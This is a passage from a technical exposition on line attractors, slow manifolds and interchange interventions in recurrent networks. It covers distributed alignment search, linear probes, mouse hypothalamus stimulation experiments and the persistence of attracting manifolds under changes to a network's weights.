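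The same network also shows the gap between stored value and output. A strongly positive or negative word had a large immediate effect on the output, which declined to its lasting level over about 50 steps. Words near the end of a review therefore counted for more than the selection vector alone would predict. This discrepancy had little effect on accuracy in this task. When the researchers added 50 blank words to the end of each review to give the state time to settle, the network misclassified about 20 more test reviews, a drop of 0.05 per cent.

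### Storing more than one number

Tasks with more categories can require several stored numbers. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained networks to sort texts by topic, such as sport or finance. With three topics, the fixed points formed a triangle, and the linearised network had two slow modes. With N topics, the network stored N − 1 numbers, a pattern they checked on artificial data with up to ten topics.

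Two numbers are enough for three topics. The network chooses the topic with the highest score, so only the differences between scores matter, and three scores have just two independent differences. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the same answer as scores of 5, 3 and 2, so treating them as the same value is another case of merging values.

In the linear case, the single selection vector becomes a set of left eigenvectors, one for each stored number. The abstraction map returns a list of values, and each input adds to every value on the list.

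The number of categories doesn't always determine how many values a network stores. Networks that predicted star ratings from one to five stored two values, which corresponded roughly to how favourable the review was and how strongly it was worded. When two labels, such as "admiration" and "approval", could apply to a text independently, the network also stored two values, because each label needed its own total. Aitken and colleagues found that strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, could reduce the number of dimensions.

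*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) still relies on this account to study networks that classify what a user wants. Like the original evidence for sentiment, the evidence from Aitken and colleagues comes from fixed points, linearisation and the observed effects of words. It identifies good candidates for high-level variables, but researchers would still have to test them with interventions.

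### Moving the state along a line in mice

The most direct intervention on a line attractor was done in living mice. Recordings had suggested that certain neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice form an approximate line attractor during fights, with position along the line tracking how aggressive the mouse is. But the recordings could not rule out the possibility that these neurons just follow a slowly rising signal from elsewhere in the brain.

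Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by stimulating chosen neurons with light. The equipment required the mice's heads to be fixed, so they watched other mice fight rather than fighting themselves, which activates many of the same neurons. The researchers fitted a two-dimensional dynamical model to the recordings. One dimension changed slowly and ran along the line attractor, and the other changed quickly and was nearly perpendicular to it.

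They then removed the fighting mice and stimulated five neurons that contributed strongly to the slow dimension, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. In eight mice, activity along the line rose with successive pulses and decayed slowly between them without returning to its starting level. The increase levelled off after the third pulse. When they stimulated five neurons from the fast dimension in seven mice, activity left the line during each pulse and then returned close to its previous position.

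In a further experiment, the researchers first moved the state along the line and then pushed it off. It returned to the new position, not to the original baseline. A system with a single resting state would have gone back to baseline both times. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that belonged to neither dimension did not move the state along either dimension.

These results match the linear theory well. Pushes along the line add up, at least until the end of its range, and pushes in other directions fade without changing the stored value. Because the mice were in darkness with no fight to watch, a rising sensory signal cannot easily explain the accumulation. The slow decay means the line attractor is only approximate.

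The researchers chose which neurons to stimulate by how strongly each dimension of the model showed up in each neuron's activity. In the linear theory, that is closer to r than to ℓ. In the two-unit example, y has no weight in r, yet a push on y changes the stored value as much as a push on x does. Stimulating the fast neurons could therefore have moved the position on the line substantially, but it left the position almost unchanged. This suggests that the selection vector gives those neurons little weight in this circuit.

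The experiment does not establish that the stored value controls behaviour. Stimulating either group of neurons caused no obvious change in what the head-fixed mice did. The same researchers had earlier found that mice with more stable line attractors were more aggressive, but that is a correlation between animals. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* likewise reports that activity along a line attractor in female mice scales with how receptive they are to mating. The neurons involved causally control receptivity, but the researchers identified the line itself from recordings.

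## Swapping a line-attractor position between two runs

Light pulses pushed the mice's neural activity along a line attractor, but the researchers could not choose the exact value it reached. In an artificial network, a researcher can read the number stored in one run and write it into another. If the stored number is a causal variable, the second run should continue as though it had reached that number by itself, and nothing else about the run should change.

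### Three swaps in a two-unit network

The swap needs the selection vector ℓ to read the stored value and the direction of the line r to write it. With the two scaled so that ℓ·r = 1, the swap is

h′ = h_base + r(ℓ·h_source − ℓ·h_base)

The term in brackets is the difference between the two stored values, and the swap moves the base state along the line by that amount. Taking the dot product of both sides with ℓ gives ℓ·h′ = ℓ·h_source, so the base run now holds the source's value exactly, even if neither state has settled. The other left eigenvectors are perpendicular to r, so the swap doesn't change the parts of the base state that are still decaying. The formula follows directly from the linear theory.

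In the two-unit network from before, y halves at every step and x gains the amount that y loses. The stored value is x + y, so ℓ = (1, 1) and r = (1, 0). Let the base run rest at (2, 0), with value 2, and let the source run be passing through (3, 2), with value 5. Three possible swaps give different results:

| Swap | New state | Stored value | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy x from the source | (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) |
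| Move along the line | (5, 0) | 5 | (5, 0) |
| Orthogonal swap along ℓ | (3.5, 1.5) | 5 | (5, 0) |

Copying x treats the current position along the line as the stored value. This fails because the source run still has 2 units of activity in y that have not yet passed into x.

The orthogonal swap replaces the base state's component along a single direction and keeps everything perpendicular to it. With v as a vector of length 1 in that direction,

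h′ = h_base + v(v·h_source − v·h_base)

If v points along ℓ, the base state moves by (1.5, 1.5). This is the smallest displacement that raises the value by 3, but it takes the state off the line. The state then moves through (4.25, 0.75) and (4.63, 0.38) toward (5, 0). If the network's output is x, the output is 3.5 just after the swap and approaches 5 over the next few steps. The swap would therefore fail a test that scores the output immediately but pass one that scores it after the state settles.

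States such as (3.5, 1.5) are common in practice. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that standard swapping methods often produce states unlike any the network reaches by itself. They consider these states harmless if the extra displacement doesn't affect behaviour.

### What distributed alignment search finds

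Instead of calculating ℓ and r from the Jacobian, researchers usually search for a direction that makes swaps work. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS). Its swap is

h′ = Qᵀ[(I − D)Q h_base + D Q h_source]

Q is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the hidden state into new coordinates without changing lengths or angles. D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to take from the source and a 0 for each one to keep from the base. Qᵀ then rotates the result back. The researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap. Gradient descent adjusts Q, but not the network's weights, until the network's outputs after swaps match the high-level model's predictions.

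Geiger and Wu's team tested DAS on a network that reads two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The high-level model has one variable for each pair. DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent, while swaps of whole units reached at most 73 per cent.

When DAS swaps only one coordinate, its formula reduces to the orthogonal swap above, with v as the corresponding row of Q. It therefore reads and writes along the same direction, so it can perform the swap along the line only if ℓ and r are parallel. ℓ and r often aren't parallel. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* reports that they point in different directions in networks trained to integrate one input and ignore another.

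If d is the difference between the source and base states, an orthogonal swap along v changes the stored value by (ℓ·v)(v·d), while the correct change is ℓ·d. If the runs include enough unsettled states for d to point in any direction, these are equal for every d only if v is parallel to the selection vector ℓ. DAS should therefore find the selection vector, not the direction of the line, if training scores outputs after the network has settled. In the two-unit network, taking v for the direction of the line would be a 45-degree error.

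If every base and source state has already settled, d always points along the line and the condition is weaker. In the two-unit network, both ℓ and r then work perfectly, but the direction halfway between them overshoots by about 21 per cent, turning a 2 into 5.62 when the source holds 5. In networks with more units, many directions can satisfy the condition, and different searches may return different ones. A high IIA on settled states is therefore weak evidence about the geometry of the attractor.

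One might avoid the search by training a linear probe to predict the stored value and swapping along the probe's direction. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B. They replaced the component along the probe's direction for a person born in one decade with the component for someone born in another, then checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. An ordinary least-squares probe predicted birth years best, but swapping along its direction gave a mean squared error of 13.7, the same as making no swap. A probe with a penalty on large weights reduced the error to 7.1, and DAS reduced it to 6.4.

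Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues trace the failure to how least squares sets its weights. The weight on a direction is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. If activity hardly varies along a direction, even a small accidental covariance produces a large weight. In a small transformer they also tested, the least-squares directions were almost perpendicular to the DAS directions, at 89.8 degrees, while the penalised probe came within 28.9 degrees of them.

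For a line attractor, the penalty can introduce its own error by shrinking the weights on directions across the line. States near the line vary little in those directions, but the selection vector may give them full weight. Suppose x has a variance of 100, y has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. A penalty that adds 1 to each variance leaves the weight on x at 0.99 but cuts the weight on y from 1 to 0.5. Swapping along the resulting direction turns a settled value of 2 into 5.6 instead of 5. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the size of the penalty by how well the swaps work, which would expose this error.

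### Two values in one network

When a network stores more than one value, orthogonal swaps can transfer one without disturbing the others only under a strict condition.

Let the two stored values be ℓ₁·h and ℓ₂·h, and suppose we want to transfer value 1 and leave value 2 alone. DAS may swap a subspace of any size. Write P for the matrix that projects perpendicularly onto that subspace, so that

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

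If the states have not settled, the difference d between source and base can again point in any direction. The swap must change value 1 by ℓ₁·d, so ℓ₁·Pd = ℓ₁·d for every d. Because P is symmetric, this means Pℓ₁ = ℓ₁, so ℓ₁ lies in the subspace. The swap must also leave value 2 unchanged, so ℓ₂·Pd = 0 for every d, which means Pℓ₂ = 0. So ℓ₂ is perpendicular to the entire subspace, including ℓ₁. The swap can therefore work only if ℓ₁·ℓ₂ = 0, in which case swapping along ℓ₁ alone is enough.

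Consider a network with three units:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ½w(t)
y(t+1) = y(t) + ½w(t)
w(t+1) = ½w(t)

Activity in w fades and adds its full amount to both x and y. The stored values are x + w and y + w, so ℓ₁ = (1, 0, 1) and ℓ₂ = (0, 1, 1). Their dot product is 1, so they are not perpendicular.

Let the base state be (1, 4, 0), with values 1 and 4, and the source state be (1, 0, 2), with values 3 and 2. The orthogonal swap along ℓ₁ adds (1, 0, 1) to the base, giving (2, 4, 1), with values 3 and 5. The swap raises value 1 by 2, but it also raises value 2 by 1. Swapping a larger subspace can't fix this, because any subspace that contains ℓ₁ is not orthogonal to ℓ₂.

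Letting the states settle first removes the problem in this network. Without input, the source moves to (3, 2, 0), and copying x into the base then gives (3, 4, 0), where both values are correct. This works because the two directions in which the resting states vary, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), are perpendicular. In a network with no fading activity, every state is already at rest, so waiting changes nothing. Waiting also narrows the test, because a swap between settled states cannot show whether the network holds the right value while it is still receiving input.

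The other remedy is to replace the orthogonal matrix Q with any invertible matrix W, and Qᵀ with W⁻¹. If the rows of W are the left eigenvectors, the columns of W⁻¹ are the right eigenvectors, and swapping the coordinate for value 1 is the same as the swap along the line. In the example, this swap adds (2, 0, 0) to the base and leaves value 2 at 4. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) uses the same pair of matrices to analyse trained networks, and notes that the right eigenvectors need not be perpendicular.

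A good reason to allow such maps is that whether two selection vectors are perpendicular depends on the scale of each unit's activity as well as on the computation. If we multiply w by 10 and divide every weight that reads it by 10, the network stores and outputs the same numbers, but ℓ₁·ℓ₂ falls from 1 to 0.01. An orthogonal swap that failed before would almost succeed. A low IIA with orthogonal maps therefore doesn't establish that a variable is missing.

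### Networks that learn to count

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) compared orthogonal and general linear maps on networks that count. Each network reads between 1 and 20 items, then a trigger symbol, and must produce the same number of responses followed by an end symbol. The networks are never given labels for the numbers. The recurrent networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs) and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), and the researchers analysed only networks that were more than 99 per cent accurate. They withheld sequences with 4, 9, 14 or 17 items from training to check that the networks generalised.

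They tested two simple programs, Up-Down and Up-Up. Both have a Phase variable that records whether the trigger has appeared. Up-Down keeps a single Count, which rises by 1 with each item and falls by 1 with each response, and it stops when the Count returns to zero. Up-Up keeps separate totals of items and responses, and it stops when the totals are equal.

Suppose the base run has read three items, then the trigger and one response, so its Count is 2 and two responses remain. The source run has read two items, then the trigger and one response, so its Count is 1. After a successful Count swap, the base run should produce one more response and then stop. The researchers trained each map on 10,000 such swaps and tested it on new ones. They counted a swap as a success only if every later symbol that the program determines was correct.

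In one version of the task, the items and responses are different symbols. In another, the same symbol serves for both, so the network has to work out from context whether to count up or down. The table gives the IIA in per cent for the Count in the Up-Down program and the item total in the Up-Up program:

| Network and task | Count, orthogonal | Count, linear | Item total, orthogonal | Item total, linear |
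|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, different symbols | 95 | 99 | 48 | 92 |
| GRU, same symbol | 37 | 99 | 25 | 97 |
| LSTM, different symbols | 99 | 99 | 54 | 98 |
| LSTM, same symbol | 96 | 99 | 86 | 98 |

With different symbols, the evidence for a Count is strong. As a GRU reads items, its hidden state moves along a line. The state jumps sideways at the trigger, then travels back along a parallel line as the GRU responds. This is close to what we would expect from a stored number plus a separate variable for the phase, although the researchers did not check whether the states along those lines are fixed points.

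The GRUs trained with the same symbol are harder to interpret. In the one that Grant and colleagues plotted, the state returned to the start of a parallel line after the trigger and moved along it in the same direction as before, at a speed that depended on the number of items. They wrote a third program to match this behaviour. It resets a Progress variable to zero at the trigger, then moves it towards 20 in equal steps, sized so that the right number of responses fills the interval. After five items, for example, each response adds 4. Even this program reached an IIA of only 58.1 per cent with an orthogonal map.

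General linear maps raised the IIA for both Up-Down variables above 95 per cent in these GRUs. Grant and colleagues' explanation, which fits the perpendicularity condition, is that orthogonal maps force each variable to be independent of the others, whereas a linear map can define one variable partly in terms of another. They also found that GRUs with more units usually had higher IIA under orthogonal maps, and suggest that variables are more likely to be perpendicular when there are more dimensions. This is plausible, since the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.22 in 20 dimensions and 0.09 in 128.

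But the linear maps also fitted the Up-Up program in the same GRUs, with an IIA above 95 per cent. Grant and colleagues point out that the Count equals the item total minus the response total, and conclude that a high IIA with linear maps is weaker evidence of which program the network uses. They do not claim that these GRUs have distinct Count and Phase variables the way the others do.

However, both programs can correctly describe the same network, with the Up-Down program giving the coarser description. If a network keeps both totals, their difference follows the Up-Down rules, so the Count is a step-consistent summary of the Up-Up program. But the Count doesn't determine the two totals. It is 2 both after five items and three responses and after three items and one response, and a swap of the item total has to distinguish these cases. A network that passes both tests must therefore retain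 more than the difference.

Linear maps do not make every program fit. The purpose-built program reached 89.4 per cent in the same-symbol GRUs and 72.2 per cent in the different-symbol GRUs, both well below the Up-Down program. Orthogonal swaps of the Count succeeded only 11 to 13 per cent of the time in small transformers, which recompute the count from the whole input at each step instead of carrying it forward.

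The table's results come from swaps of 16 or 64 dimensions, whichever worked better, but a position on a single line should need only one. When Grant and colleagues limited the linear map to one dimension, the IIA for the Count was 94 per cent in the GRUs with different symbols but 68 per cent in those with the same symbol. A single position along a line therefore describes memory well in the first group and poorly in the second. Swapping individual units works even less well. In an LSTM with 20 units, two closely tracked the Count, but copying both from source to base gave an IIA of only 40 per cent.

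Swaps also failed more often when the counts were large and when the base and source counts were far apart. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variables graded, even though the task uses whole numbers. They suggest that the networks get more practice with small counts, since counting to 15 passes through every smaller count, and that the data used to train the maps has the same imbalance.

An imperfect direction would also explain the effect of distance. If each swap overshoots by 5 per cent of the difference between the counts, a change of 4 is off by 0.2 and still rounds to the right number, but a change of 15 is off by 0.75 and does not. A curved line would have a similar effect, because a single ℓ becomes less accurate the further the state moves. Checking whether the errors grow in proportion to the distance would test both explanations.

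### Setting a value and pushing it

A swap sets the stored value. In the two-unit network, swapping in a 5 makes the value 5 whether the base run stored 2 or 40. A push adds a fixed vector δ to the hidden state, which changes the value by ℓ·δ, so the result depends on the previous value. Pushing by (0, 3) turns 2 into 5 and 40 into 43. Words in a review and pulses of light both act as pushes.

A hard intervention, unlike a push, cuts a variable off from its past. Geiger and colleagues call the DAS swap a soft intervention because it leaves part of the base run's hidden state in place. But if the swap works, it replaces the base run's stored value entirely, so it is a hard intervention on that variable. The intervention lasts only one step, after which an input worth 1 moves the value from 5 to 6 as usual.

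Setting a value can reveal problems that pushing it does not. Suppose a network stores two copies of a number and outputs their average. Pushing one copy up by 3 raises the output by 1.5 in every base run, so a researcher who doesn't know the exact strength of the push would notice nothing wrong. Setting one copy to 5 should make the output 5, but the output is 3.5 if the base run had stored 2 and 2.5 if it had stored 0. This dependence on the base run reveals the other copy.

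The same check detects a slightly wrong direction. When the states in the two-unit network have settled, swapping along the direction halfway between ℓ and r produces about 1.21 times the source value minus 0.21 times the base value. Varying the base while keeping the source fixed therefore measures how completely a swap sets the variable.

In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) modeled the brain activity that electrodes record as generated by a few hidden variables that follow some update rule. Recordings alone usually cannot determine those variables, because different sets of variables and rules can generate the same data. Tolle's team proved that hard interventions can determine the variables, up to their names, scales and zero points. The proof assumes that for every pair of variables, some intervention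 sets one and not the other, and that the system visits the whole range of states.

They then tested interventions that were not fully hard. Their simulated system had two basins, and each intervention combined an external input with some fraction of the variable's normal dynamics. When the input was simply added to those dynamics, their method recovered the hidden variables poorly. Recovery improved gradually as the interventions became harder, and the correlation between the true and recovered variables reached 0.98 with fully hard ones.

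The method assumes hard interventions, which partly explains its poor results with additive ones. Tolle and colleagues therefore also fitted a standard model that correctly treats inputs as additive, and a more flexible one that could represent either kind of intervention. Neither reached 0.98, even under the conditions that suited it best. Results were similar for a simulated neuron that fires rhythmically. The study did not vary hardness in a line attractor, so the evidence applies only indirectly to stored positions.

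In one study's simulations of a line attractor, more interventions improved recovery of the attractor's variables, and interventions of many different sizes worked better than repeated ones of the same size. Swap experiments can likewise vary the size of the intervention by pairing base and source runs across the whole range of stored values. If most pairs hold similar values, an error that grows with the distance between them could easily go unnoticed.

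## Slow manifolds, where the stored value drifts

In Sussillo and Barak's averaging network and in the sentiment network, the stored values drifted slowly even without input. A high-level rule that keeps the value constant is therefore slightly wrong at every step, and the errors add up.

### Why almost any change of weights breaks the line

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, study a line attractor small enough to solve by hand. It has two units that inhibit each other, with activities x₁ and x₂:

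dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

The weight matrix W has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and each unit receives a constant input of 1. Time is continuous here, so a direction in which the state does not move has an eigenvalue of 0.

Both speeds are zero wherever x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neither activity is negative, so the resting states form a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The eigenvalue across the segment is −2, which means the gap between x₁ + x₂ and 1 shrinks by about 86 per cent in each time unit. The eigenvalue along the segment is 0, so the difference z = x₁ − x₂ doesn't change and can store any number between −1 and 1.

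The segment exists only because both units stop changing under the same condition, x₁ + x₂ = 1. After the weights change, each unit generally has its own line of resting states, and the two lines either cross at one point or do not cross within the range of possible activities. The lines still coincide only if unit 1's weight onto itself changes by exactly as much as its weight onto unit 2, and unit 2's weight onto itself changes by exactly as much as its weight onto unit 1. Random changes have zero probability of meeting both conditions.

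Ságodi and colleagues find that small random changes to all four weights leave one fixed point with probability 3/4 and three with probability 1/4. Their conditions also show that in half of all cases the only fixed point is at one end of the segment, and every stored value drifts there. In a quarter of cases the only fixed point lies between the ends, and every value drifts towards it. In the remaining quarter there is an attracting fixed point at each end and a saddle between them.

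Rings of resting states, which can store an angle, are just as fragile. In a six-neuron model of how flies keep track of their heading, random changes to the weights replaced the ring with 2 to 12 separate fixed points. Within a certain range, scaling a given change up or down didn't alter the number of fixed points.

### What survives

Although the resting states disappear, the line they formed hardly moves. The persistent manifold theorem, which goes back to work by Neil Fenichel in 1971, explains why. Let s be the position along the original set of resting states, n the remaining coordinates of the hidden state, and ε the size of the change to the network. Near the resting states, the network then follows

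ds/dt = ε g(s, n, ε)
dn/dt = k(s, n, ε)

where g and k are smooth functions. If ε = 0, s never changes, and the resting states are the solutions of k(s, n, 0) = 0.

The theorem requires the set of resting states to be connected, closed and bounded, and the change to the network to be small in both its values and its slopes. The most important condition is normal hyperbolicity. For a line attractor, this means that at every point on the line, every eigenvalue for the directions across it has a real part below the same fixed negative number, so the pull towards the line can't fade to zero anywhere along it.

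Under these conditions, any sufficiently small change smoothly deforms the original line or surface into a slow manifold. The manifold's distance from the original and the speed of the state along it are both at most proportional to ε. The manifold still attracts nearby states, and a state on it can leave only at an edge.

Attraction at a few points isn't enough. Ságodi and colleagues also examined a network built with an earlier method, which fixed the network's behaviour at three points on a ring. Pushes within the plane of the ring died away, but pushes out of the plane as small as 0.00001 typically made the state leave the ring permanently. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to a ring like this.

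The two-unit network needs an extra check because the function max(0, ·) isn't smooth. For networks built from such functions, the line must attract states from everywhere, which it does here. The theorem excludes the earlier integrator because its line is infinitely long. Ságodi and colleagues mention extensions to unbounded sets but expect real neural activity to stay within bounds.

These equations run in continuous time, but trained networks update in discrete steps, so Ságodi and colleagues treat each step as a short stretch of continuous time. With a step of 0.1 time units, the eigenvalues 0 and −2 become 1 and 0.8, which describe a line attractor in the discrete form used so far.

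### A line attractor that becomes a switch

Suppose both inhibitory weights change from −1 to −1.01. As long as both units are active, the difference z and the sum n = x₁ + x₂ follow

dz/dt = 0.01z
dn/dt = 2 − 2.01n

These equations have the form the theorem uses, with ε = 0.01. The sum now settles at about 0.995 instead of 1, so the line has barely moved. But the stored value grows as exp(0.01t):

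| Time | Start at 0.2 | Start at 0.5 | Start at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.55 | −0.11 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 1.00 | −0.27 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Growth stops near the ends because one unit reaches zero. At (1, 0), the total input to unit 2 is 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, so the unit stays at zero. The same happens to unit 1 at (0, 1). Both states are stable, and a saddle at z = 0 separates their basins.

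Over 10 time units the stored value changes by about 10 per cent, so the network is a usable memory for a continuous number. After several hundred time units the network retains only the sign of that number, unless the value started extremely close to zero. The same weights therefore support a continuous variable over short times and a binary one over long times.

A change to −0.99 instead makes z decay as exp(−0.01t), so the network eventually loses the stored value. After 10 time units, a stored 0.2 has become 0.18 in this network and 0.22 in the other. A short test with a little noise could easily fail to distinguish the two networks, even though their long-term behavior is opposite.

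### Reading the value off a curved manifold

On an exact line attractor, a stable fibre contains all the states that settle at the same point. This definition stops working once the stored value drifts. In the −1.01 network, every state with a positive z settles at (1, 0), so grouping states by where they settle gives the basin label but loses the stored value.

We can recover the number by grouping states according to the moving state they converge to. In the −1.01 network, two states that share a value of z but differ in n approach each other as exp(−2.01t), whereas two states with different values of z initially move apart as exp(0.01t). In general, a fibre contains the states that approach one another at the fast rate at which the manifold attracts nearby states, and each fibre meets the manifold at one point. The abstraction map τ gives every state on a fibre the coordinate of that point,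 which could be the distance along a curve or the angle on a ring.

Step consistency then follows from the definition. If h catches up with a state m on the manifold, then the successor of h catches up with the successor of m. The new value of τ therefore depends only on the old one, and the high-level rule G is the network's motion along the manifold. This argument assumes that every nearby state catches up with exactly one point on the manifold, which is a separate classical result about normally hyperbolic manifolds. Persistence guarantees only that the manifold exists and attracts.

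A ring shows how fibres can curve. Let r be a state's distance from the centre and θ its angle. In a simple ring attractor that Ságodi and colleagues use,

dr/dt = r(1 − r)
dθ/dt = 0

so every state except the centre moves straight in or out to the circle r = 1. The fibres are straight rays, and τ is the angle θ. Now replace the second equation by dθ/dt = 1 − r. The circle still consists of resting states, but a state turns on its way there and settles at the angle θ − ln r. The fibres are spirals. A state at r = 2 and θ = 0 settles at −0.69 radians, so reading its present angle as the stored one gives an error of 40 degrees.

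Curvature also changes the swap, because the formula for a line attractor moves the base state in a straight line, which would carry it off the circle. The swap should instead rotate the base state about the centre by the difference between the two values of τ. This transfers the stored angle and leaves r, the part that is still settling, unchanged.

A simulation can approximate the fibres of a large trained network, which nobody can write down. The researcher runs the network without input until the fast part has decayed, then reads the position on the manifold. In the −1.01 network, 5 time units are enough to shrink the fast part to less than 0.01 per cent of its original size, while z grows by 5 per cent. Dividing z by 1.05 then recovers its starting value. This works only if the two rates are far apart, because otherwise the value drifts a long way before the fast part decays.

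### Hold the value fixed, or model the drift

Suppose a swap in the −1.01 network replaces a stored 0.2 with 0.5 from a source run. The rule "keep the value" predicts 0.5 at all later times, but the network holds 0.55 after 10 time units and 1.00 after 100. With a tolerance of 0.1, the swap passes a test at 10 time units but fails at 100. An abstraction with this rule therefore needs a stated time horizon and error bound, such as "constant to within 11 per cent for 10 time units". Alternatively, the high-level rule can include the drift, in this case dz/dt = 0.01z until z nears an end.

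Ságodi and colleagues provide a bound that can set the horizon. Averaged over starting points on the manifold, the distance between the state after time t and the state it started from is at most

t × (the highest speed anywhere on the manifold)

The same bound holds for every starting point, because no state can move further than its top speed multiplied by the elapsed time. In the −1.01 network, z changes by at most about 0.01 per time unit while both units are active. The bound after 10 time units is therefore about 0.1, and the average error is about 0.05. At long times the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the length of the manifold.

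There is a good case for keeping the simple rule and stating how long it holds. Ságodi and colleagues point out that if working memory lasts a few tens of seconds, drift that takes 1,000 seconds has no practical effect. The simple rule also applies to many networks, including the −1.01 and −0.99 networks, which each need their own drift rule. Finally, the ideal it describes is always close by, since Ságodi and colleagues prove, as a converse of the persistence theorem, that a change no larger than the highest drift speed turns an attracting slow manifold back into an exact continuous attractor.

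Modelling the drift captures facts about cause and effect that the simple rule leaves out. The drift rule predicts that errors push values outwards in one network and inwards in the other, and it predicts what a swap would do after a long delay. It also contains the basin label as a coarser variable, since the sign of z never changes without input. But it requires estimating the drift at every point of the manifold, and for each input if the drift depends on the input.

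The choice depends mostly on what the abstraction is for. The simple rule with a horizon is usually enough to explain how a network solves a task of fixed length, and it is much easier to understand. Any claim about sequences longer than those the researchers tested must account for the drift. Repeating the same swaps with several delays would show how soon the simple rule fails.

### How trained networks drift

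Ságodi and colleagues trained networks on two tasks that require remembering an angle. In one, the network adds up a changing angular velocity for 256 steps. In the other, it receives a target direction, waits 50 to 400 steps and then outputs it. They trained ten networks for each of three sizes and five designs, including GRUs and LSTMs, and added noise to the hidden state during training. To find the slow manifold, they ran each network for 16 times the length of the task and kept the parts of its path where the speed was below a thousandth of its maximum.

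All the accurate networks had a slow manifold that matched the shape of the remembered variable. For networks that tracked one angle, this was usually a ring on which stable fixed points alternated with saddles. Less often, the state circled slowly on a doughnut-shaped surface. Networks that tracked two angles had a doughnut-shaped manifold of fixed points and slow paths between them. In the example networks, one eigenvalue was close to zero and clearly separated from the next, as normal hyperbolicity requires.

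After 256 steps, the error in the remembered angle stayed below the speed bound. Over unlimited time, the average error depended more on the number of fixed points and was roughly inversely proportional to it. With 12 evenly spaced fixed points, alternately stable and unstable, no angle can drift by more than 30 degrees, while with 4 the limit is 90 degrees. Networks that performed equally well at the training length could perform very differently on longer runs.

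These results support the stated-horizon approach, since one simple description covers networks whose fixed points differ. But the analysis covered only networks with an error below about 1 per cent, and training with noise itself favours manifolds that attract. The researchers also didn't transfer an angle from one run to another, so the angle is still only a candidate for a causal variable, though a well-supported one.

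### Fitted rules for the drift

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) fits the drift instead. The method starts from a fixed point, finds the slow directions there and extends them into a curved manifold on which the state stays. It then fits polynomial equations for the motion on that manifold. Unlike the persistence theorem, it doesn't need a single separation between fast and slow motion to hold across the whole state space.

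They applied it to a 100-unit network trained on the decision task from Mante and colleagues' monkey study. With a constant sensory input, a single equation described the motion along the manifold:

dz/dt = a₁z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + a₄z⁴ + a₅z⁵

Here z is the distance from an unstable fixed point along the slow direction. The network's states were on average about 0.007 from the fitted manifold, and the normalised error in the predicted paths was about 0.03. The unstable fixed point lay between two stable ones, one for each decision. With the sensory input off, the supposed line attractor was a slow manifold, and states near the usual starting point drifted slowly along it towards one stable fixed point.

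A 256-unit network that remembers an angle needed two equations. Its "ring attractor" was a closed loop made of two paths, both running from an unstable fixed point to the same stable one. Almost every starting angle leads to that stable point, so the network would lose the angle entirely if left alone for long enough. Marraffa and colleagues note that small changes to the network would destroy a continuous ring of fixed points, but the loop as a whole would survive them.

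A fitted drift rule is also accurate only for a limited time. For a network that generates sine waves, the reduced model oscillated at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz. These frequencies are very close, but after 50 seconds the two would be half a cycle apart. This may be one reason the reduced model's normalised path error was much larger, at about 0.5.

Another obstacle to using these reduced models in swap experiments is that the method reads a state's slow coordinates by projecting it perpendicularly onto the slow directions, which ignores the fibres. For the decision network, the comparison with the full network starts only after the fast activity has decayed, so it shows that the equations predict well for states near the manifold. A swap may insert a state away from the manifold, and the researcher would then have to let that state settle before reading its value.

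### Flatter manifolds and their limits

The stored value drifts less in some network designs than in others. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) built a network in which inhibitory units track overall activity and excitatory units divide their input by that signal. The visual cortex appears to control its sensitivity in a similar way. The researchers trained the network on the same two kinds of task and compared it with GRUs and LSTMs.

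About 90 per cent of the divisive networks formed a reliable ring, compared with less than half of the GRUs and LSTMs. A ring counted as reliable if slow states covered at least a quarter of the circle, which is a lenient standard. But Ságodi and colleagues found slow rings in the GRUs and LSTMs they analysed, so part of the difference may come from training settings and from their decision to keep only accurate networks.

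The GRUs and LSTMs did not learn the task with a silent delay at all, but the divisive networks did. When Gu and colleagues started the divisive networks from states at the end of trials and ran them without input, the output drifted by at most 0.001 to 0.0001 per step. On a circle of radius 1, the output can therefore drift at most 23 degrees over 400 steps at the higher speed and 2.3 degrees at the lower.

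Most of the fixed points in these networks were "marginal", meaning that the largest eigenvalue was within 0.001 of 1. This only approximates a continuous attractor. An eigenvalue of 0.999 gives a memory of about 1,000 steps, which is finite, though well beyond the 512 steps of a trial.

The divisive networks also had simpler weights. In the velocity task, with 256 units, about 35 to 38 independent directions accounted for 99 per cent of the weights' total squared strength, compared with more than 240 in the GRUs and LSTMs. This could make the stored variable easier to find, although these are directions in the weights, and there are far more of them than stored values.

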